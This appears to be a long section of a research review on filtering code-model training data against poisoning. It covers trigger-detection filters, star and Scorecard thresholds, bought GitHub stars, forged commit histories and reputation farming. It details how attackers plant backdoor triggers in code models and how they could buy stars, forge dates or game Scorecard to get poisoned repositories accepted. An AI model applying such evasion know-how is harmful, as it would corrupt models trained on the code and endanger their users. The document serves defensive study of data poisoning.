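An attacker who avoids common triggers has to use something unusual, which a content filter can look for. *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents DetBadCode, a filter based on the observation that ordinary code is repetitive and inserted triggers disturb its patterns.

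The filter first trains a very simple language model, which predicts each token from the three before it, on about 2,000 clean pieces of code. For every piece of suspect code, it then deletes one token at a time and checks whether the rest becomes less surprising to the model. If $H(s)$ is the model's surprise at a piece of code $s$, and $s \setminus t$ is the same code without token $t$, the suspicion score of the token is

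$$S(t)=\sum_{s \text{ containing } t}\max\bigl(0,\;H(s)-H(s\setminus t)\bigr).$$

Adding up the scores over the whole dataset is essential. In one example, the attacker's trigger was the token "rb", attached to names in the code. The harmless token "hex" looked more suspicious than "rb" in a single piece of code, but "rb" scored far higher over the whole dataset. The filter takes the ten highest-scoring tokens, drops those that are spread evenly across the dataset's labels, and checks whether each remaining token could be removed without breaking the code. It then deletes the examples that still look suspicious.

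Yuan and colleagues tested the filter on five kinds of poison in four datasets, with 1 percent of the training examples poisoned. The poison used odd tokens in names, renamed variables or lines of code that never run. The filter caught every poisoned example in all 20 combinations, with an average false-positive rate of 8.3 percent. Its fastest runs took five minutes. When the researchers designed triggers to look more natural, the filter still caught about 95 percent of the poisoned examples on average.

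These are excellent results for the attacks tested, but those didn't include any of the attacks on code completion described above. The researchers say that the filter is unsuitable for triggers in comments and may be less effective against formatting styles. It would probably also miss the original attack by Schuster and colleagues. In that attack, the trigger is an ordinary line of code that needs a setting, and the poison supplies a real but insecure one. The lowest poison rate the researchers tested was 1 percent, about 150 times the rate in an attack that succeeded with 20 poisoned functions in a set of 300,000. A trigger in so few examples would add little to a score summed over the whole dataset.

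The filter also depends on the source of its clean code. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the clean sample cut recall from 100 percent to almost zero. So even this content-based defence needs someone to decide which code to trust, although 2,000 pieces of code are much easier to vouch for than millions of repositories.

### Poison added after the filter

The attack papers describe attackers who publish poisoned files and hope a dataset builder collects them, but in the experiments the researchers build the dataset and then add the poison themselves.

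In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) trace a bad completion back to the training files that caused it. Their attacker boosts the popularity of a poisoned repository, but they made the poisoned examples from files already in their corpus of Python repositories with at least 100 stars. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work on code poisoning generally draws its poison from "an existing pool of clean files" and that each poisoned sample has to survive collection. Their own experiments also start from ready-made benchmarks.

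| Study | Source of the clean code | How the poison got in |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | The 3,400 Python repositories with the most stars | Researchers altered selected files and added the results |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | 18,310 public repositories, with no stated star threshold | Researchers added it after removing duplicates |
| Yan and colleagues | Repositories with at least 100 stars, according to Gao and colleagues, who followed the same procedure | Made from existing clean files, according to Lee and colleagues |
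| Wang and colleagues | CodeSearchNet, taken from popular repositories | Researchers altered functions in the dataset |
| Tran and colleagues | Generated scripts and an existing collection of public code | The attacker trains the model, so there is no collection step |
| Yuan and colleagues | Four standard benchmarks | Researchers altered 1 percent of the training examples |
| Gao and colleagues | Repositories with at least 100 stars | Researchers made it from files in the corpus |

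None of these studies tests whether requiring a minimum star count would have kept poisoned files out of the training data, because the files never had to meet one. Where the clean code came from well-starred repositories, the experiment in effect treats the attacker's files as if they did too. The success rates therefore apply only to poisoned files that have already been accepted into the training data.

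The same shortcut bypasses duplicate removal. Schuster and colleagues inserted a few lines into copies of files from the training corpus, producing poisoned files that averaged about 225 lines. The rule Hugging Face used for The Stack v3 would probably have grouped most of them with their originals and kept whichever version had more stars. Aghakhani and colleagues made 160 poisoned files from only ten originals, and for the plain and Covert attacks the 16 copies of each were identical. Removing exact duplicates after adding the poison would have left ten poisoned files for each of these attacks. A real attacker could write more varied files, as the researchers point out, but these experiments don't measure how well the attacks would work after ordinary cleaning.

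In the cost formula $cn/k$, the studies estimate $n$, the number of poisoned files an attack needs. The count of functions per repository gives a rough idea of $k$, how many of these files one source can carry. The studies do not estimate $c$, the cost of getting a source accepted, which a reputation filter is meant to raise.

To fill this gap, a test would have to give the attacker a budget to spend on stars, old accounts or accepted pull requests before the builder applies the filter and trains the model. Running the existing poisoned files through a star filter would not be enough. Those files have no repositories of their own, so the researcher would have to invent their star counts, and the invented counts would determine the result. For example, a filter with a threshold of 100 stars would catch all the files if each were assigned zero stars, but none if each were assigned 200.

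## Filtering code by stars, security scorecards and version history

The simplest reputation filter for code keeps only repositories with a minimum number of stars. Several early code datasets used one as a rough guide to quality. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this filter produces a better model. The paper came out of BigCode, the open research project that built the first version of The Stack.

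### A five-star threshold

The team started from 268 gigabytes of cleaned, deduplicated Python, Java and JavaScript. They applied one further filter at a time and trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on what was left. One filter required at least five stars. Another dropped files in which comments were less than 1 percent or more than 80 percent of the text. A third removed near-duplicates more strictly, using the same five-token runs and 0.7 threshold that Hugging Face later used for The Stack v3. The last dropped files with unusually few characters per token, which are often of poor quality.

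The researchers estimated how often at least one of a model's 100 attempts at a programming problem would pass hidden tests. They also removed single lines from working programs and counted how often each model restored the exact line. The table gives the changes in percentage points relative to a model trained without the extra filter.

| Filter | Data removed | Solving problems | Restoring a line |
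|---|---|---|---|
| At least five stars | 69% | 3 to 6 worse | 4 to 10 worse |
| Share of comments | 20% | Up to 2 better on one benchmark, sometimes worse on the other | 2 worse to 2 better |
| Stricter near-duplicate removal | 20% | 1 to 4 better | 4 worse to 3 better |
| Characters per token | 5% | About the same | 3 to 4 better |

Only the star filter made the model worse at both tasks in all three languages. The loss was moderate relative to the performance of the unfiltered model, which solved 33 to 36 percent of the problems in one benchmark and 54 to 67 percent in the other.

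Ben Allal and colleagues concluded that the star filter left a dataset that was both smaller and lower in quality. The filter removed over three times as much data as any other. Because every model trained on 118 billion tokens, the star-filtered model repeated each of its files about three times as often as the unfiltered one. This repetition might explain the result, but the gap opened early in training, presumably before repetition mattered much.

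More than 40 percent of the files came from repositories with no stars. Raising the threshold from five stars to ten would have removed another 5 percent of the data, so the ten-star rule in daVinci-LLM probably removes little more data than a five-star rule would.

In *OpenCoder*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with two models of 1.5 billion parameters. The model trained on files from repositories with at least five stars again did worse on HumanEval, although its training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was lower. The researchers think the star filter left files that were more alike, which made them easier to predict but less useful for training. They also report plenty of well-structured, algorithmically rich code in the "filtered data", apparently meaning the files that the filter removed.

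Diversity is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not include a third model trained on a random sample of the same size, which would have separated the effect of less variety from the effect of less data.

Both experiments measured how well models write working code. Neither counted security flaws in the models' output or included poisoned files, so the results show how much a star filter reduces coding performance, but not whether it protects against insecure or poisoned code.

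### What five stars would stop

A filter that removes 69 percent of the clean data lowers the poison rate only if it removes more than 69 percent of the poison. To cut the poison rate tenfold, it would have to remove about 97 percent of the poison.

The recall might well be that high against an attacker who ignores stars, because a new, unknown repository usually has none. An attacker who knows the threshold can open five accounts or buy five stars, which reduces the recall to zero. The filter still removes most of the clean data, so the poison rate rises to about 3.2 times what it was.

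That increase may not matter much if attacks depend on the number of poisoned documents, as the pretraining experiments suggest. But the builder would have given up two-thirds of the data and some of the model's ability without removing any poisoned files.

With a higher threshold, an attacker would need more stars to get a poisoned repository through the filter. The SantaCoder figures suggest that raising the threshold from five stars to ten removes little extra data, and the same may be true of somewhat higher thresholds. However, no threshold would stop poison that enters a popular project through a pull request.

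### How Scorecard rates a project

The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, is an industry group hosted by the Linux Foundation. In 2020 it launched Scorecard, a free tool that rates how a project is run instead of how popular it is. It is meant for maintainers who want to improve their project's security and programmers deciding whether to depend on a component.

*Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) counted 20 checks, 18 of which run by default. Each gives a score from 0 to 10, or no result if there isn't enough evidence. OpenSSF assigns every check a risk level, which determines its weight: 10 for critical, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. If $s_i$ is the score on check $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, the overall score is the weighted average

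$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

taken over the checks that gave a result.

The only critical check that runs by default looks for automated scripts that a stranger could hijack. Checks rated high include whether someone reviews changes before they are merged and whether the project is active. The check for a file explaining how to report security flaws is rated medium, and the check for a licence is rated low.

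Scorecard examines settings, files and activity records, but very little of the code itself. *DCI* (2026) notes that Scorecard checks whether a project uses code analysis tools but doesn't evaluate the quality of the code directly. It would flag a poisoned file only if the file happened to break one of its rules.

OpenSSF also warns against relying on Scorecard's overall score, because very different projects can receive the same number. Since version 5, users can check for individual behaviours instead. The latest release appears to be version 5.5.0, from early 2026, which skips checks that don't apply to the type of repository being examined. MacPorts, a package manager for macOS, still listed that version in August.

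### Whether scores predict vulnerabilities

Researchers have tested Scorecard against known vulnerabilities, with conflicting results. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) examined 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python. Models based on Scorecard's individual checks explained at most 12 percent of the variation in the number of reported vulnerabilities. Packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities, by about half a vulnerability per point.

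The likely reason is that the most widely used packages attract more people looking for flaws. Packages in the sample averaged 72 million downloads. The sample also contained only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so it could not show whether well-run projects are more likely to have none.

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, used a much larger sample of 146,951 npm repositories, also counted vulnerabilities in each project's dependencies, and adjusted for size, age, downloads and number of contributors. This time, repositories that scored above the median had an estimated 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities than comparable ones below it. Repositories had 16.4 on average, though half had no more than one.

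Part of this association is probably built in. The overall score includes a check for known vulnerabilities, so a project with many of them automatically scores lower. When the researchers used 12 other checks instead, they explained 38 percent of the variation, which is stronger evidence that the practices are related to security. Contrary to expectation, though, repositories that practised code review had more known vulnerabilities than otherwise similar ones that did not.

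Even a strong relationship would be weak evidence about poison. These studies use vulnerabilities listed in public databases, which would not include a freshly planted file because nobody has reported it yet. Poisoned files also need not contain a vulnerability. The teal heron files, for example, contained none that a database could list.

### How ordinary repositories score

No published study seems to have run Scorecard on the repositories in a training corpus. OpenSSF scans about a million projects every week, chosen by how many other projects depend on them directly. Even if The Stack v3 included all of them, they would make up less than half a percent of its 224 million projects. The corpus builder would have to score the rest, and OpenSSF leaves three checks out of its weekly scan because they need too many queries to GitHub.

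Studies of particular groups suggest that most repositories would score badly:

| Group | Repositories | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Research software | 5,937 | 2.9 |
| Farming software | 55 | 3.3 |
| Apache Software Foundation projects | Not given | 3.9 |
| Large general projects used for comparison with farming software | 11 | 5.2 |

The figures for research software and Apache come from *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026), and the others from *AgOSS* (2026). The Apache Software Foundation is long established and its projects run much of the web, yet a threshold of five would exclude more than half of its projects in the study. The 11 large projects averaged more than 15,000 stars and nearly a thousand contributors, compared with 186 stars and 17 contributors for the farming software. A project's Scorecard result depends partly on whether it has enough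 people to follow Scorecard's rules.

Results for single checks are similar. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues, 2022) collected scores for about a million npm and PyPI packages. Around a third showed any sign of code review, and about 10 percent protected their main branch, the official copy of the code, against careless or unauthorised changes. Only about 3 percent had a security policy. In the later npm sample, 87 percent of repositories scored zero for maintenance. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 69 percent of the components used in software containers also scored zero.

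All of these are packages or components published for others to use. A training corpus also contains homework, abandoned experiments and personal settings files, so its typical score is probably even lower.

A low score often means only that a project is small or finished, but an automatic filter would reject it anyway. OpenSSF's documentation gives the example of a library that checks whether a number is even, which would rarely need maintenance. Requiring reviews is also impractical for a project with one active developer.

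### How a hostile owner would score

An attacker who sets up a repository to poison training data can follow the rules more carefully than most honest owners do. The table uses OpenSSF's descriptions to group the 18 default checks by what an owner needs to get full or nearly full marks.

| What the owner needs | Checks | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable files and settings | Safe workflows, limited access for automated scripts, no compiled programs, no known vulnerabilities, fixed versions of dependencies, an update tool, signed releases, packaging, automated tests, randomised testing (fuzzing), code analysis, security policy, licence | 74% |
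| A repository over 90 days old with weekly commits | Maintenance | 7% |
| A second account to approve changes | Code review, most of branch protection | 14% |
| Contributors from several companies, or a badge for good practice | Contributors, best-practices badge | 5% |

Many of these checks only confirm that something is present. The check for an update tool, for example, confirms that the owner has enabled one, but not that it runs or that anyone accepts its changes. The contributors check reads the company name from each user's profile, so three accounts with invented employers might satisfy it.

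Suppose an attacker works alone with one account, waits three months, gets no badge, and protects the main branch only against deletion and rewriting. With full marks for files, settings and maintenance, the repository would score about 8.3 overall. Adding a second account that approves every change would raise the score to about 9.4. The highest score among the 146,951 npm repositories was 9.1. The 8.3 and 9.4 are calculated from the published rules, and nobody seems to have tried this, but the attacker could lose many marks and still score at least as high as a typical Apache project.

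An attacker can get an ordinary Scorecard score without making any effort. Scorecard averages only the checks that return a result, so a repository with no scripts or releases isn't penalised for unsafe scripts or unsigned releases. A day-old repository containing only source files and a licence therefore scores about 2.6, close to the median for research software. A threshold low enough to keep most honest projects would probably admit this repository too.

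OpenSSF acknowledges in its documentation that the review check can fail because reviewers may miss malicious code, collude with the author, or be the author using a "sock puppet" account.

These Scorecard checks were designed to stop an outsider or a hijacked account from slipping something into an honest project. Compulsory review and a protected main branch make that harder. High marks on those two checks might therefore be useful evidence against poison submitted by pull request, but only if the builder has some other reason to trust the owner, since high marks don't show that the owner isn't the attacker.

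### Finding later fixes in version history

Another approach uses a file's later history instead of its project's standing. In *Cracks in The Stack* (2025), Jahanshahi and Mockus searched The Stack v2 for files that somebody had since corrected. This training dataset, released in 2024, is the predecessor of the version described earlier.

The method depends on Git, the system that records changes in most public code. Git gives every version of a file a fingerprint computed from its content, so identical copies have the same fingerprint wherever they are. The researchers looked up each file's fingerprint in World of Code, an archive of nearly all public repositories that holds over 26 billion file versions, and searched for commits that had replaced that version with a new one. They counted the old version as buggy if the commit message contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error", and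 as vulnerable if it contained a CVE number, the identifier for a publicly catalogued vulnerability.

This works across repositories. If a student copied a file in 2015 and the original project fixed it in 2017, the archive links the student's unfixed copy to the fix.

The table gives results for the full dataset and for a smaller version that its builders had deduplicated and filtered. All figures except the totals are estimates from a random sample of one in 128.

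| | Full dataset | Smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| File versions | 583 million | 87 million |
| Share with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Of those, share updated by an apparent bug fix | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Share never changed since creation | 58% | 53% |

About 3 percent of the full dataset and 1.5 percent of the smaller one are therefore files with a known bug fix. Jahanshahi and Mockus also searched all of the smaller dataset for vulnerabilities and found 19,944 files, about one in 4,400, with a newer version whose commit message cites a CVE. The messages cite 6,947 different CVEs.

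The builders had collected old copies of these files. The median date of the commits that corrected them was June 2020, about four years before the dataset's release.

The counts are approximate because they rely on what programmers wrote in commit messages. When the researchers checked 20 commits by hand, three were not clearly bug fixes. A commit that repairs a vulnerability may also change unrelated files, which the method would count as vulnerable too. It also misses every repair whose message doesn't say what it was for. The researchers reasonably assume that removing flawed files would improve a model's output, but they did not train a model to test this.

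### Poison that someone has corrected

Version history works well for filtering out known mistakes because honest programmers have already found and fixed them. It works for poisoned code only if someone notices the poison and publishes a corrected version.

A poisoned file in the attacker's own repository will rarely be corrected, because the attacker has no reason to fix it and other people don't normally repair code in obscure projects. Correction is more likely when the poison enters an established project by pull request. If the maintainers discover it and clean up the file, the archive will link every copy of the poisoned version to the clean one. A builder who updates the dataset before the next training run could then remove all the poisoned copies, although this would not change models already trained on the file.

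The researchers' list does not include words such as "revert" and "remove", so the method might not classify the cleanup as a fix. Jahanshahi and Mockus recommend applying all updates, not only apparent fixes, which would solve that problem. But if the maintainers delete a malicious file, there is no newer version to find.

Automatic updating could also let an attacker introduce poisoned code. Because the method accepts newer versions from any public repository, someone could copy a popular clean file, insert poison, and publish the change as a security fix. A tool that always took the newest version would replace the clean file with the poisoned one. This attack is an inference from the method's description, and no one has demonstrated it. A builder could reduce the risk by accepting updates only from the project where the file originated, or by deleting outdated files instead of replacing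 them.

However, finding the original project is not easy. About 15 percent of the files in the full dataset appeared in more than one project, and for two-thirds of these, the source listed in the dataset was not the earliest one in the archive. For roughly one file in ten, a star filter or a Scorecard threshold would use the rating of a project that had copied the file, not the one that created it. If an honest, popular project copied a poisoned file, the file would gain that project's reputation.

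The researchers also suggest that builders prefer code with a history of changes. They argue that files nobody has ever changed are probably little used and poorly tested, because the first version of a program is rarely free of errors. They have no direct evidence that unchanged files are worse. Used as a filter against poisoning, this rule would catch files that an attacker uploaded once and left alone, but the attacker could get past it by making one small edit to each file.

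### The price of each filter

Some losses in the table below are shares of volume and others are shares of repositories or files, so they are only roughly comparable. The last two columns are inferences from how the filters work.

| Filter | Clean data lost | Poison it could remove | What a prepared attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least five stars | 69% of volume | Files in repositories that few people have noticed | Five stars |
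| A Scorecard maintenance score above zero | 87% of npm repositories | Files in new or inactive repositories | A repository over 90 days old with a few recent commits |
| An overall Scorecard score of at least five | More than half of Apache projects, probably far more of a general corpus | Files in repositories with poor security practice | Mostly files and settings |
| No files that have never changed | 53% of files in the smaller Stack v2 | Files uploaded once and left alone | One edit per file |
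| Newer versions in place of outdated files | None, but 10% of files in the smaller Stack v2 change | Poison that someone has corrected | A file that nobody else corrects |

Replacing outdated files is worthwhile apart from any protection against poisoning, if the builder can trust the source of the updates. The other filters discard at least half of the data they apply to. Researchers have measured how only one of them affects the model, and it made the model worse. These losses might be acceptable if the filters gave real protection, but a patient attacker can meet every requirement more easily than an honest student who doesn't know it exists.

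Combining the filters would make it slightly harder to get a source accepted, but it would not limit how many poisoned files that source could contain. A single repository with five stars, three months of regular commits, tidy settings and one edit to each file would pass them all, and it could hold all 250 documents that the simplest pretraining attack needs. The attacker would have to meet the requirements only once, while the builder would lose every legitimate repository that failed any of them.

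## Bought stars and forged commit histories

Websites sell GitHub stars openly, so the cost of passing a star filter is easy to estimate. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) lists seven sellers found through a Google search in July 2024. All of them set a minimum order, so an attacker who needs five stars has to buy at least 20. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the listed prices.

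| Price per star | Minimum order | Cost of passing a 5-star threshold | Cost of passing a 100-star threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 100 | $10 | $10 |
| $0.12 | 20 | $2.40 | $12 |
| $0.12 | 50 | $6 | $12 |
| $0.21 to $0.41 | 100 | $21 to $41 | $21 to $41 |
| $0.38 | 100 | $38 | $38 |
| $0.67 | 100 | $67 | $67 |
| $1.62 | 50 | $81 | $162 |

The cheapest order of stars that passes a five-star threshold costs $2.40, and it would also pass the ten-star rule in daVinci-LLM. Passing a 100-star threshold costs $10. These prices are upper limits, since an attacker can also open five accounts for free and use them to star any number of repositories.

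The prices give a rough value for $c$, the cost of getting one source accepted. If a single repository holds all 250 documents that the simplest pretraining attack needs, a 100-star threshold adds $10 to the cost of the attack, or four cents per document. If the builder took at most ten documents from each repository, the attacker would need 25 repositories and $250. A limit of one document per repository would raise that to $2,500. Limiting the documents taken from each repository therefore adds far more to the attacker's cost than the star threshold does.

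Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, bought 50 stars for each of 25 new Python projects in May 2023, and the stars arrived over a few days. They compared these projects with similar ones and found no detectable effect on downloads, forks, pull requests or other activity. They acknowledge that a larger or longer campaign might have had more effect. But a poisoner who only has to pass a star filter doesn't need programmers to use the project.

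The accounts behind those stars were all created around 20 April 2023, about three weeks before the purchase. A builder who counted only stars from accounts at least a year old would have excluded them all. But older accounts are for sale too. *Stargazers Ghost Network* (Terefos, 2024), a report for the security company Check Point, describes a dark-web advertisement offering a trusted account with an "aged" repository for $2. The same seller charged $10 for 100 stars.

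### How StarScout finds bought stars

He et al. built StarScout, a tool for finding bought stars. It searches GHArchive, a public log of GitHub activity, for two patterns that sellers find hard to avoid.

The first is low activity. StarScout looks for accounts that gave one star, did at most one other thing in the same repository on the same day, and never appeared in the log again. Some of these accounts belong to honest people who signed up and lost interest, so the tool ignores any repository with fewer than 50 suspicious stars. The researchers chose 50 because sellers often set that as their minimum order.

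Sellers who reuse their accounts leave a different pattern, which the researchers call lockstep. To deliver each order on time, many of the same accounts have to star the same repositories within a short period. StarScout looks for a group of accounts $U$ and a group of repositories $R$ such that

$$|U|\ge n,\qquad |R|\ge m,\qquad \text{and each } r\in R \text{ gets stars from at least } \rho n \text{ accounts in } U \text{ within a time } \Delta t.$$

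The researchers set $n=50$, $m=10$, $\rho=0.5$ and $\Delta t=30$ days. A group must therefore include at least 50 accounts and ten repositories, and each repository must get stars from at least 25 of the accounts within a 30-day period, which can differ between repositories. Checking every possible group would take far too long, so StarScout uses a search method that Facebook had used against fake "likes". This method can miss some groups.

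Sellers' accounts also star famous projects to look normal. StarScout therefore counts a repository as having a fake star campaign only if it got more than 50 suspected fake stars in one month, these made up more than half of that month's stars, and suspected fakes make up more than 10 percent of its stars overall.

The researchers measured StarScout's recall on the malware campaign that Terefos had investigated. The campaign's operators ran accounts that starred and forked repositories containing links to malware. StarScout found 688 of the campaign's 847 repositories (81 percent) and 11,903 of its 15,672 accounts (76 percent). The test included only repositories with more than 50 stars, so it did not measure how well StarScout detects smaller purchases.

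Nobody outside GitHub can easily prove that a star is fake, so the researchers could not measure false positives directly. Instead, they checked how many of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. About 90 percent had, compared with 5 percent of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. This strongly suggests that most of the flagged repositories were involved in some kind of misconduct, though it doesn't prove that they bought stars.

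### Using StarScout as a filter

A dataset builder could use the public tool StarScout to subtract suspected fake stars before applying a threshold. If the tool removed 76 percent of an attacker's stars, the attacker would need to buy about 417 to keep 100, which would cost $42 at the lowest price. A bigger order may also be easier to detect. But the tool wouldn't help with a five-star threshold, because an order of 20 stars is below the tool's minimum of 50.

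A stricter rule that excluded every repository with a fake star campaign would let people sabotage each other's projects. Shen and Sood bought stars for projects whose owners had not asked for them. Anyone could do the same to a rival, and $10 worth of stars might be enough to get a small project excluded from the training data.

Some projects that buy stars contain genuine code. The researchers read the descriptions of several hundred campaign repositories that were still online and classified about 17 percent as AI projects, many of them academic papers or start-up products. Start-ups have a motive to buy stars because some investors treat stars as evidence of success.

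### What the campaigns looked like

In data from July 2019 to December 2024, StarScout found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, about 1.8 percent of all stars in the data. It identified fake star campaigns in 18,617 repositories, involving 301,000 accounts. The practice grew sharply in 2024. In July, 16.66 percent of the repositories that gained 50 or more stars had fake star campaigns, so a high star count was a poor guide to real interest in newly popular projects.

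The campaign repositories less often had other signs of popularity. Only 78 appeared on GitHub Trending, a page that lists projects attracting sudden attention, although the archive of that page covers just five programming languages. The researchers could link 229 repositories to 738 published software packages, 70 percent of which had no other package depending on them.

A filter that required dependents as well as stars would therefore have rejected most of these projects. It would also reject most legitimate code, since few people publish their programs as packages. And it might not work for long, because an attacker can publish a second package that depends on the first. Few of the people running these campaigns had reason to do so, since they mostly wanted others to download a file.

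How long an account has been active is less helpful. Although 84 percent of campaign repositories were active for less than ten days, the accounts that starred them in lockstep were active for about as long as ordinary users who give stars.

The accounts' activity was more revealing. About 78 percent of the campaign accounts did almost nothing except give stars. Another 15 percent looked more realistic, creating repositories and adding commits, and the researchers could not tell from some profiles whether the owner was genuine. A builder would need the full activity records of everyone who had starred a repository to use this signal, and The Stack v3's metadata doesn't include those records.

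### Who writes the date on a commit

A project's commit history can be forged, though it looks harder to fake than stars because it seems to record years of work. Git, the software that creates the history, runs on the programmer's own computer and accepts whatever name, email address and date the programmer gives it. Git's manual documents options for overriding a commit's author and date, which have honest uses such as crediting the person who wrote a change that someone else is adding to the project.

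GitHub displays the author and date recorded in each commit when the programmer uploads the project. For *Unverified Commits*, researchers at the security company Checkmarx uploaded a commit dated 2010, before either the account or the repository existed, and GitHub added it to the account's activity graph for that year. An attacker could fill in years of such activity automatically. The researchers also showed that an attacker can credit commits to a well-known programmer, who then appears among the project's contributors without being notified.

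GitHub itself records when an account or a repository was created, so a builder could look for commits dated earlier than either. That would catch careless forgeries, but it would also flag honest programmers who moved an old project to GitHub from elsewhere.

Attackers can also inflate the number of commits without forging anything. *The GitVenom campaign*, published on Securelist by Kaspersky, another security company, describes hundreds of fake projects containing malware. Many had a file containing only the time, and a program committed an update to it every few minutes. An update every five minutes would add more than 8,000 commits a month. Sophos' *The strange tale of ischhfd83* describes similar automated commits in another set of malicious repositories.

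The number of commits is one of the few facts about contributions in The Stack v3's metadata, so a builder might use it as a filter. Forging commits should get a repository past that filter, and should also satisfy Scorecard's maintenance check once the repository is old enough.

Forged details are even more convincing in a project with a real history. In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to insert malware into other people's Python projects, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. They replaced each project's latest genuine commit with an altered version that kept the original message, author and author date. A filter that relied on those details would attribute the commit to a trusted author and detect no recent change, in a project whose stars and age were also real.

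### What a signature proves

Programmers can guard against impersonation by signing their commits. The programmer keeps a secret key and registers the matching public key with GitHub, which uses it to check that the signature fits the commit. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, commits that pass this check get a "Verified" label. A signature covers the whole commit, so attackers who alter a signed commit can't reuse its signature and must either sign the new version themselves or leave it unsigned.

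Unsigned commits get no label by default, so a forged name doesn't trigger a warning. A user can turn on GitHub's vigilant mode, which marks unsigned commits in their name as "Unverified". According to GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits*, the mode also marks a commit as "Partially verified" if someone else signed it but named the user as its author. By these rules, an attacker can sign a commit with their own key, name someone else as the author and still get the "Verified" label if that person has not turned on vigilant mode.

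Even a valid signature shows only that someone with access to the key or the account approved the commit, not who that person is or whether they are honest. A poisoner can register a key and sign every poisoned commit. GitHub also signs changes that people make through its website, so someone who takes over an account can get the "Verified" label without the owner's key. GitHub keeps the label on old commits after the owner revokes a key, even if the key was stolen.

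For a dataset builder, the most useful part may be the time at which GitHub verified a signature, which it stores in a record that nobody can edit. If GitHub verified a commit in 2025, the commit existed by then, whatever date the author wrote on it. A late verification doesn't prove forgery, because GitHub introduced these records only recently and adds them to older commits when it next checks them.

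Requiring signed commits would make it harder for attackers to impersonate reputable contributors, but they could still build reputations of their own. The requirement would also exclude every honest programmer who doesn't sign.

### Padded profiles

Some people have made themselves look experienced by attaching their names to other people's finished work. In June 2024, OpenSSF warned maintainers about accounts commenting on old issues (threads for reporting bugs or requesting features) and approving old pull requests. In the warning, *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs*, Pursell (2024) said that this made outsiders seem to have contributed to the projects.

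These approvals have no effect on the code, since maintainers accepted or rejected the changes long ago. But *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2024) explained that the user's activity feed then shows their approval of an accepted change to a famous project. OpenSSF knew of no attack that had used a profile built this way.

A variant makes a project appear to have accepted a stranger's pull request. Solar Designer (2024), in a reply also titled *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs*, passed on an example involving Linux. Linux developers email their changes to Linus Torvalds, who runs the project, and GitHub only holds a copy of the result. In March 2024, someone submitted a GitHub pull request containing a set of changes that another developer had emailed to Torvalds about two hours earlier. When Torvalds accepted the emailed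 changes and the copy on GitHub updated, GitHub marked the stranger's pull request as merged because it contained the same commits.

A builder who counted accepted pull requests without checking who wrote the commits would have credited this person with a contribution to Linux. That check would have exposed the trick, so a count that includes it is still useful. Comments and approvals on closed pull requests should not be counted.

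Software can detect some of these tricks. *Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for eight kinds of abuse on GitHub, including fake stars, automatic updates, borrowed names and padded profiles. On 392 labelled cases, the detector scored above 89 percent for every kind of abuse on measures including precision (the share of flagged cases that are real abuse) and recall (the share of real abuse that it flags).

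Half of those cases were abuse and half were normal behaviour. Abuse is probably much rarer on GitHub as a whole, so false alarms could easily outnumber real cases.

### Waiting before using new code

One defence that takes little effort is to wait. A builder could copy repositories in January, check in July which of them still exist, and drop the rest. Other people would have had six months to notice and report malicious projects, and the builder would not need to know what was wrong with any of them.

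The StarScout figures make this check look promising. If it removed 90 percent of poisoned repositories and 5 percent of clean ones, the poison rate would fall to about a tenth of what it was. The builder would lose much less clean data than with a five-star filter. However, the check may remove obscure repositories more often than the ones the researchers used for comparison, which had at least 50 stars.

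It isn't clear how long the wait would have to be. The 90 percent includes repositories that had been online for anything from weeks to years before the researchers checked, and the researchers don't report how quickly each one disappeared. Most of the campaigns took place in 2024, so many of the repositories must have disappeared within about a year. GitHub can also act faster. Terefos reported in July 2024 that GitHub had removed about 1,559 of the malware network's repositories since May.

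The builder would have to measure the wait from the date of the first copy, because commit dates are so easy to forge. The builder should also train on that first copy, made in January, rather than on whatever is in the repository in July. Otherwise, an attacker could publish clean code, wait, and add the poison just before the second visit. Researchers found a repository that began as an ordinary-looking machine learning project and gained a link to malware six months later.

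For a builder starting from The Stack v3, whose copies date from the summer of 2025, most of the wait is already over, but the builder would still have to query GitHub about every project. The delay would also leave the model with less knowledge of the newest programming tools, though the builder could make exceptions for projects with a long record.

The main doubt is whether poisoned repositories would disappear at all. The campaigns in the StarScout data were mostly crude. The deleted repositories often had names advertising pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency trading bots, and many probably contained malware. Such repositories attract complaints from victims and copyright owners, and security software can recognise some of the files.

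People have much less to complain about in a repository meant to poison a model. The teal heron files work as described, apart from printing "quack", and don't steal anything from programmers who run them. An insecure default looks like an ordinary mistake. The attacker doesn't need visitors either, so the project can have a dull name and no advertising. Once a builder has copied the files, the attacker only has to leave them online.

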